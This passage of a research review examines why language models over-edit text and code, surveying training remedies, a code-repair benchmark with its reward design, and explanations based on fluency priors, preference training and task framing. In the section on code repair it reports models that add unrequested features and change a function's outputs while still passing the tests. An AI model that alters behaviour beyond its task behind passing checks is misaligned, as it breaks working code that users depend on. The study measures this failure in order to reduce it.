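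Including the original correct sentences removed about a third of the false edits and only two correct ones. The added pairs were less efficient, removing about five false edits but also four correct ones.

Staruch and colleagues also tried training in two stages, first on faulty sentences and then only on correct ones. In the second stage, the model learns only to leave text alone. They controlled how strongly it learned this with the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model:

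| Learning rate in the second stage | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 65% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 0.0000003 | 74% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.0000005 | 79% | 32% | 0.61 |

The highest rate shown makes the model miss more than two-thirds of the errors. Finding the best rate also takes several training runs for each model and dataset.

In *A Chain-of-Task Framework for Instruction Tuning of LLMs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues try to reduce overcorrection in Chinese text by changing the training data. They break the analysis of a grammatical error into smaller tasks and train models on those as well as on correction.

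### What each remedy costs

Voting, PoCO and minimal-edit training have all been tested on the BEA-2019 test essays, and two of the studies used the same Gemma 2 model:

| Method | Correct edits per 100 reference edits | False edits per 100 reference edits | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, prompt with four examples | 64 | 46 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2, same prompt with voting | 60 | 32 | 0.64 |
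| GPT-3.5 with PoCO's trained filter | 68 | 19 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2, trained for minimal edits | 69 | 17 | 0.77 |

Voting reduced false edits by about 30% but also removed some correct edits. Training Gemma 2 reduced false edits by more than 60%, and the trained model also found more errors than the untrained one. Reducing over-editing therefore doesn't always mean missing more errors, at least when the training data resembles the text that the model will correct.

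That condition matters because the Gemma model and PoCO's filter were both trained on the collection the test essays came from. They may have learned its annotators' habits as well as general restraint. A company with its own style guide might see less improvement unless it trained them on its own corrections.

Voting needs eight answers for every sentence, while a fine-tuned model needs only one but must first be trained. Each training run for Staruch and colleagues took two to three hours on two to four high-end graphics processors (A100s), but the training data consisted of about 63,000 sentences that people had already corrected, taken from two collections. PoCO also needs training data, and it runs two models on each sentence.

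### Repairing code with a known minimal fix

Reference corrections make it hard to tell how much of a model's extra editing is unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem with their 400 damaged programs, which were functions averaging ten lines. The damage included replacing "<" with "<=", shifting a list boundary by one and reversing a sort order. Half of the minimal repairs change a single token, and none affects more than two lines.

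The researchers gave each model two versions of the same request. Both asked it to fix and complete the function, and the second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They tested 50 model settings, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. In this table, the pass rate is the share of repairs that pass all the function's tests, and excess edit distance covers only the repairs that pass:

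| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, with added clause | Excess, plain request | Excess, with added clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all settings | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 91.8% | 93.2% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
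| GPT-5, with reasoning | 71.3% | 78.5% | 0.438 | 0.228 |

The added clause lowered the excess in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40. On average, the excess fell by a third and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. Rewriting less probably gives a model fewer chances to break something that already works. But the choice of model mattered more, as GPT-5.5 with the clause still made much larger edits than Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

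Stricter wording reduced the excess further. For Qwen3 (14B), the excess was 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the added clause. It fell to 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch and to 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%.

Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most models compared, but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. With the added clause, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2 edit more. Larger models didn't consistently make smaller edits either. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models given the plain request, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

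Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair, that repair had the lower excess in 95% of cases when they judged ease of review and 97% when they judged faithfulness to the original. Excess therefore matches what developers care about in this setting.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what the extra edits did in 530 working repairs with very high excess, from five models. About 64% of the repairs added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% reworked how the function processes its data instead of fixing the faulty step, and 24% added features such as more elaborate charts. These categories overlap.

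The most worrying group is the 35% that changed the function's outputs or side effects while still passing the tests. These are the closest equivalent in code to a grammar correction that changes a claim. In one case, a function was supposed to write its measurements to a file one record per line, but GPT-5.5 made it write a single array, which could break another program that reads the file line by line.

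### Training a model to make small repairs

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3 (4B), on 4,141 damaged programs using four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the minimal repairs and trains it to reproduce them.
- Filtered fine-tuning has the model generate eight repairs of each program, then trains it on the three smallest that work.
- Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest.
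- Reinforcement learning has the model try 16 repairs, scores each one and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

For reinforcement learning, the reward was

r = 0.1 − e, if the repair passes the tests

r = −0.2, if it fails

where e is the excess edit distance. A working repair with an excess of 0.02 earns 0.08, and one with an excess of 0.15 earns −0.05. If the excess is above 0.3, a working repair scores worse than a failed one, so the reward discourages large rewrites very strongly.

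They tested the trained models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also measured how training affected performance on a general coding benchmark, where the untrained model scored 32.6%:

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
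| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Direct preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the best results on familiar bugs, but the model seems to have learned to reverse those particular kinds of damage. When the bugs were of new kinds, it left more than half of the programs unrepaired, and its very low excess editing was measured only on the minority it repaired. Reinforcement learning repaired about as many programs as direct preference optimization with roughly half the excess editing, and was the only method that didn't lower the general coding score.

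The penalty for extra editing was essential. Rewarding only correct repairs gave an excess of 0.189 on new bugs, compared with 0.050 for the full reward, and a lower pass rate of 73.5%. Rewarding only small edits gave an excess of 0.070 and a pass rate of 77.5%. The small-edit reward worked because every program had a bug with a known small repair, so an edit close to that repair usually fixed the bug.

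Training on Python also reduced over-editing on real Java bugs. The small model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate slipped only from 7.4% to 7.0%. These bugs were much too hard for a model of this size, so the excess figures come from only a few successful repairs. Training the model for 100 steps took about three hours on eight A100s.

### What may not carry over to prose

The reward depends on tests that check whether a repair works, and prose has no such tests. Rewarding the model for matching a human reference could teach it to ignore real errors. Language models used as judges often approve small changes of meaning, and a judge that prefers smooth sentences would also reward the rewriting that the developer wanted to prevent.

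Penalizing larger edits is also harder to justify in prose, where a sentence can have many good corrections of different lengths and a short edit can do more harm than a long one.

Another difference is that every program contained a bug, so a model that returned the code unchanged always failed the tests and got the same penalty as for any other failed repair. Many sentences in a well-written report need no correction, and the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of training would teach a model to recognize them. Staruch and colleagues' results suggest that including correct text in the training data would help.

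Instructions to preserve text also seem to have a bigger downside for prose than for code. In code, the added clause improved the pass rate, but asking for minimal edits in the 2026 grammar tests lowered every model's recall by at least six percentage points. A learner's essay has errors of varying seriousness, so a cautious model may skip the doubtful ones. There is less room for this in code, where a damaged function has only one or two bugs and the model is told that something is wrong.

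Some evidence suggests that rewarding restraint can work in prose. *CSRP* trains a model to correct Chinese in three stages, the last of which uses reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty for unnecessary edits. The model's precision was 57% on a benchmark of native speakers' sentences. DeepSeek-V2.5, using Chang and Zhu's three-step prompt, reached 19% on a benchmark of the same name. Much of that gap probably comes from the earlier training stages, which taught the model about Chinese errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

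## Whether over-editing comes from fluency priors or preference training

Over-editing may come from pretraining, which teaches a model to favour typical text, or from preference training, which rewards answers that look better to raters. Models may also misread the request. Training can reduce over-editing, but how developers should do this depends on the cause. If raters' choices cause it, collecting better choices should prevent it, but if pretraining causes it, developers have to train models to leave text alone.

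### What each explanation predicts

A fluency prior is a model's learned tendency to give higher probability to typical, smooth text. It helps a model correct "every days" to "every day", which is much more common. But it also makes the model favour "searches for ways to learn English" over "searches for the way to learn English", which is correct but unusual. If the fluency prior is the main cause, models should over-edit before any preference training, mostly by replacing unusual wording with common wording.

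Preference training could cause over-editing because raters comparing two corrections notice a smoother sentence more easily than they notice that one correction left a good sentence alone. If so, over-editing should increase after preference training, and the extra edits should be the kind that impress raters.

According to the task-framing explanation, a model over-edits because it treats "fix this" as "make this good". Zhu and colleagues call over-editing a "task-framing mismatch" because the models in their code tests behaved as if they had been asked for robust code, when the task was to restore the original. If this is right, the models can already make small edits, and a clearer request should remove most of the problem.

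| Explanation | Before preference training | After preference training | With a clearer request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency prior | Already over-edits | Little change | Some over-editing remains |
| Preference training | Over-edits little | Over-edits more | Depends on what raters rewarded |
| Task framing | Depends on how the model reads the request | Depends on how the model reads the request | Most over-editing disappears |

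These explanations are compatible. For example, a model may have learned to read "fix this" as "make this good" because raters rewarded that reading. Task framing describes how the model misreads a request, while fluency priors and preference training describe where it learned the habit.

### Both causes in one formula

In preference training, developers usually try to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. They maximize

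average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence measures how much the output probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily to penalize that change. The standard solution is

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. The old probability contains the fluency prior, along with anything the model learned from supervised fine-tuning. The reward contains the raters' preferences. Both depend on the request, so a clearer request can change either.

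When we compare two outputs, Z cancels out:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

In an invented example, a model correcting the sentence about school can return only the minimal version or the over-edited one. Before training, it over-edits with a probability of 20%, so the odds of over-editing are 0.25. Raters slightly prefer the over-edited version, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises them to 1.85, a probability of about 65%.

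Changing the starting probability or the reward gives very different results:

| Over-editing before training | Reward advantage of the over-edited version | Over-editing after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 65% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 88% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 3% |

Both causes can therefore act at once. In the main example, the model already over-edited 20% of the time, and the reward more than tripled that rate. The same reward would have had a much smaller effect on a model that started at 2%. Real training only approximates this formula, because developers stop before reaching the exact solution.

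The two causes may also be linked, because raters like familiar text too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that annotators tend to prefer answers that a base model (one with only pretraining) considers more probable, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose part of the reward equals α × log(old probability). The formula then becomes

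new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(rest of the reward / β)

If α equals β and the rest of the reward is the same for both versions, training squares the old probabilities and rescales them. A 60% chance of over-editing rises to 69%, but a 20% chance falls to 6%. This bias therefore increases over-editing only where the starting model already favours the smoother version. If raters instead judge how familiar a text sounds without considering the source, the smoother version could gain whichever version the starting model favours.

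### Overcorrection without preference training

Preference training isn't necessary for over-editing, because correction systems overcorrected before developers used preference training. The translation post-editing systems of 2018 and 2019 often made good translations worse. A Chinese grammar corrector described in *Chinese Grammatical Correction Using BERT-based Pre-trained Model* (2020) replaced a noun meaning "experience" with the verb the sentence needed, but also added a word meaning "would" or "could". The extra word made the sentence more fluent, but it wasn't in the reference correction.

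The clearest evidence for a fluency prior comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*. They used base models, which had received no preference training, and gave them no instructions. Their method scores each possible correction by multiplying two probabilities:

score = P(correction as ordinary Chinese) × P(source, if the writer meant the correction)

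The language model supplies the first probability. The second comes from how often writers type the right character, one that sounds the same, one that looks similar, and so on.

In one example, Xiaoming wants to go to Suzhou, a lesser-known city in Anhui province. Its name sounds much like that of a famous city in Jiangsu province, also spelled "Suzhou" in English. The language model gave the famous city a probability of 0.0039 and the correct one 0.000003, a ratio of 1,300 to 1. Writers type the intended character 96.2% of the time and one with the same pronunciation 2.3% of the time, which favours keeping the original by about 42 to 1. Combined, the two ratios still favour the famous city by about 31 to 1, so the system wrongly changes the destination to that city.

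Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to the source when the model was unsure of the next word. They also tested what happened without the second probability. The model then chose the likeliest text from characters that matched, sounded like or looked like those in the source, and nothing favoured keeping the original. These are the shares of error-free sentences that a 7-billion-parameter base model changed:

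| Text | Nothing favouring the original | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learners' sentences | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| Novels | 96.2% | 13.6% |
| Official documents | 52.9% | 1.3% |

An unconstrained fluency prior can damage correct text. But the language model in this method isn't given the source, so it can't copy from it. Copying is much easier for a chatbot, which has the source in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much over-editing the prior causes in ordinary use.

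A stronger language model can over-edit less. When Zhou and colleagues used their full method with a simple model that only counts how often short sequences occur, it changed 23.5% of the error-free sentences in official documents, compared with 5.4% with a small neural model and 0.4% with a 13-billion-parameter model. A better model probably assigns higher probability to expressions that are rare but correct.

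Supervised training can also cause overcorrection. BERT, an older network that learned by filling in hidden words, changed at most 0.6% of error-free sentences when Zhou and colleagues used it in their method. *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* (2020) likewise found that BERT-based correctors tended to copy the source and miss errors. But a version trained on 34 million artificial corrections changed 6% to 26% of error-free sentences, depending on the collection. The texts and methods differed, so this comparison is rough.

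Yu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Corpora from a Model Calibration Perspective for Chinese Spelling Correction*, attribute some overcorrection to false errors in artificial training data, which teach a model to "correct" text that was already right. When they cleaned the data, their BERT-based system produced fewer false positives. So a system can over-edit because of its training examples, even without a strong fluency prior or any preference training.

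### Comparing versions of the same model

In early tests, ChatGPT overcorrected more than GECToR, but this doesn't show that preference training was responsible, because the two systems also differ in size, training data and how they produce corrections. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training. Several studies do this for writing, but not for correction.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings of essays, stories, news articles, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and used another language model to help remove broken output from the base models. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained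 models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

The post-trained models also shared fewer long phrases with a large collection of text from before 2023. Post-training seems to add a style of its own, since we might expect more shared phrases if it only strengthened a preference for common wording. This fits the idea that raters reward a particular kind of polish. However, post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

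Post-training can remove a stylistic habit as well as strengthen one, and its effect varies by model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) on ten essay topics. The base model used four dashes in about 8,000 words, and the post-trained version used none. The post-trained version also used 5 special formatting features, compared with the base model's 28. An OpenAI model used 14 dashes per 1,000 words, which the paper attributes to OpenAI's preference training. The paper has no base version of that model for comparison, so the dashes could have another cause.

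Studies of diversity come closer to isolating the effect of preference training. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, simulated groups of people with language models and measured how much their concepts varied. Models with preference training generally showed less diversity than versions that had received only supervised training on instructions, and no model was as diverse as people. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites another study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the diversity of answers and direct preference optimization reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

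A similar difference appears when people write with a model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike, but writing with GPT-3 did not. The added similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the users' own text was unaffected. The users decided what to keep, so the study doesn't test how either model edits.

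Less diversity doesn't necessarily mean more over-editing, since a model that always returned the minimal correction would have no diversity. But if preference training makes a model's stylistic changes more consistent, it could weaken the voting method described earlier, which removes an edit only if it appears in too few of the model's attempts. None of these studies tested this.

### What raters and reward models favour

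Preference training can increase over-editing only if the reward favours larger edits. Human raters often prefer fluent rewrites, as when the crowd workers scored GPT-4's grammar corrections above human references. But most research on reward models (the scoring models that stand in for raters) concerns the length of answers, which isn't the same as the amount of editing.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with an ordinary reward model and found that longer outputs tended to get higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and padded answers to maths problems and found that an older reward model rewarded padding, but some of the best current ones penalized it.

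*What to Edit Next* (2026) provides direct evidence that a biased reward can produce padding. It describes a system that suggests further edits to an image, with a reward model trained on users' clicks. When the researchers added words to ten suggestions without changing the edits they described, the reward model scored the padded version higher in all ten pairs. When they trained the system on that reward alone, its suggestions grew from 11.9 to 17.0 characters on average, mainly through unnecessary modifiers. The suggestions are very short, but the additions are similar to putting "local" before "school".

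However, heavy editing often makes a text shorter. When language models rewrote arguments in *CLEAR* (2025), the average length fell from about 2,116 to 1,779 characters, while the words became longer. A reward for length alone wouldn't explain this.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, studied preferences between minimal corrections and rewrites more directly. They trained a reward model, SURE, on 2,400 pairs of corrections, using only pairs on which three language models agreed. The models judged grammar, faithfulness to the source and fluency, none of which penalizes a needless change that keeps the meaning.

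Ryu and colleagues then tested SURE on human judgements from SEEDA that compared a rewriting system with a traditional correction system. SURE agreed with the human preference 73% of the time, while ERRANT, which counts matching edits, agreed only 40% of the time. Training a corrector with SURE as the reward would probably encourage more rewriting than training it with ERRANT, although they used SURE only for evaluation. Including rewrites in SURE's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on SEEDA's edit-by-edit judgements of individual sentences, from 80.8% to 79.1%.

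Some developers have deliberately rewarded larger changes. *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google model trained for open-ended rewriting. Its preference data came from a program that scored a rewrite 0 if it changed too little, failed a check on meaning, or had a length that didn't suit the request. The program measured change by dividing the number of word edits by the length of the source, and the published minimum for this edit ratio was 1.2. The minimal correction of the sentence about school makes three edits to an 11-token source, a ratio of 0.27, so it would score 0.

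That threshold may contain an error, because the edit distance between two texts can't exceed the length of the longer one. A shortened text therefore can't have a ratio above 1, so every response to a request to shorten a text would fail. But the program clearly penalized small changes, and the researchers also removed examples with unexpectedly small changes from the supervised training data. Discouraging small changes makes sense for a tool that people use to rewrite whole passages, but the same model might over-edit if asked to correct one word.

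Experts can have good reasons to prefer heavily edited text. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. Experts generally preferred the writers' versions to versions edited by a model, and preferred both to the unedited paragraphs. The unedited paragraphs had problems such as clichés and unnecessary exposition, so editing them was justified. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute some of the models' florid, repetitive writing to raters who favoured longer answers in preference training, but they cite earlier work for this and don't test it themselves.

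Language models used as judges may also favour typical text for reasons that predate preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it judged other texts. A developer who replaces human raters with a model may therefore reintroduce the fluency prior through the reward.

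### How much a clearer request helps

Clearer requests reduce over-editing but usually leave much of it in place. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to preserve the original code, excess edits fell by only about a third, which is less than the task-framing explanation predicts. Asking for at most three changed lines worked much better, so models may need a very specific request before they stop trying to improve the code.

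Repair difficulty doesn't explain the over-editing either. Among the kinds of bug that caused the most over-editing, repairs to list ranges that started or ended one position off had both the highest pass rate, 87%, and the highest excess edit distance, 0.353. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small bug of this kind leads a model to treat the rest of the function as possibly faulty. That fits the task-framing explanation, in which the model can fix the bug but misjudges how much other code needs changing.

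Examples can make a request clearer than instructions do. Zhou and colleagues asked models to correct the spelling in patients' medical questions. A 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model changed 77.5% of the error-free sentences with instructions alone and 4.4% with ten worked examples. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, the figures were 3.8% and 3.1%. The instructions alone evidently didn't make the task clear enough for Baichuan2, though they did for Qwen1.5. Some of Baichuan2's mistakes may have been in the format of its answers, which the examples would also have fixed.

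A request to copy text is a harder test for the task-framing explanation, because it doesn't ask for any improvement. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, showed models images of printed pages and asked for all the text, and nothing else. They had scrambled some of the words, for example changing "standard" to "sdanartd". A faithful copy would keep the scrambled spelling. These are the shares of scrambled English words that several systems changed back to the ordinary word:

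| System | Scrambled words restored |
| --- | --- |
| Traditional text-recognition programs | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | 27.4% |
| olmOCR-2 (7B), trained to read documents | 58.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the restorations to the models' language priors. That is plausible, because the original word is much more probable than the scrambled one. But the strength of the prior can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, a capable language model, restored none of the words, while olmOCR-2, trained specifically for this kind of task, restored more than half. The prompt also didn't specify how to handle misspellings, so some models may have treated them as printing errors.

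### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

Preference training can reduce over-editing whatever caused it. In the invented example, a model over-edits 20% of the time before preference training and 3% afterward if the over-edited version gets a reward 0.2 lower. The original 20% could have come from pretraining, supervised examples or both.

We can draw only limited conclusions about the cause of over-editing from Zhu and colleagues' training experiments. Rewarding a model for small repairs reduced over-editing, even when they trained only a small set of added parameters. They conclude that minimal editing is largely a learnable preference rather than a new skill. But a model could lack that preference either because raters rewarded larger edits or because no stage of its training rewarded small ones.

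The same problem applies to prompts. If a strict request stops a model from changing "likes" to "enjoys", the request may have corrected a misunderstanding or overridden a preference for "enjoys" that the model learned in pretraining. In the formula, the request can affect both the old probability and the reward, so a better result doesn't show which one caused the improvement.

Even if over-editing increased after preference training, that wouldn't prove that raters favoured larger edits. The extra training might have changed the model in other ways, or the preference data might have contained mostly requests for new writing and few for corrections. A model could then apply what it learned from writing essays when asked to fix grammar.

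### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies compares the base, supervised and preference-trained versions of one model on the same correction task. Open models make this comparison possible. For example, the Allen Institute for AI has released versions of its Tülu 3 models from several stages of training.

The test texts should include sentences without errors, some of them correct but unusual, and sentences with planted errors so that the minimal correction is known. Every version of the model would correct the same texts, once with a plain request and once with a strict one. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so each version should do the task with the same worked examples. Each should also do it without them, because the examples make the request clearer.

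The researchers could also avoid the base model's difficulty with instructions by comparing probabilities directly. For each source, they would prepare a minimal correction and an over-edited one, then calculate the probability that each version of the model assigns to them. Because longer texts usually have lower probabilities, the researchers would look at how the odds between the two corrections change from one training stage to the next. Including some over-edits with common wording and others with polished but less common wording would help separate a fluency prior from a preference for polish.

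To test preference training itself, the researchers would train copies of the supervised model on different preference data. One copy would learn from ordinary human preferences. Another would learn from pairs in which both answers changed the source by about the same amount, so that the raters' choices couldn't reward larger edits. A third would receive the same amount of training on randomly assigned preferences, to show the effect of the extra training alone.

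They could then check the result against the formula. If the reward model gives an over-edited version an advantage of 0.2 and β is 0.1, its log-odds should rise by about 2. A much smaller or larger change would suggest that the reward doesn't fully explain the result.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
| --- | --- |
| The base model already over-edits, mostly towards common wording | Fluency prior |
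| Over-editing first appears after supervised training | Habits learned from the examples |
| Over-editing rises with ordinary preferences but not with pairs matched for the amount of change | Raters' preference for larger edits |
| A strict request removes most over-editing at every stage | Task framing |

Several of these results could occur together, in which case the experiment would show how much each stage contributed to over-editing in that model. Other developers use different data and rewards, so they would have to repeat the experiment on their own models.
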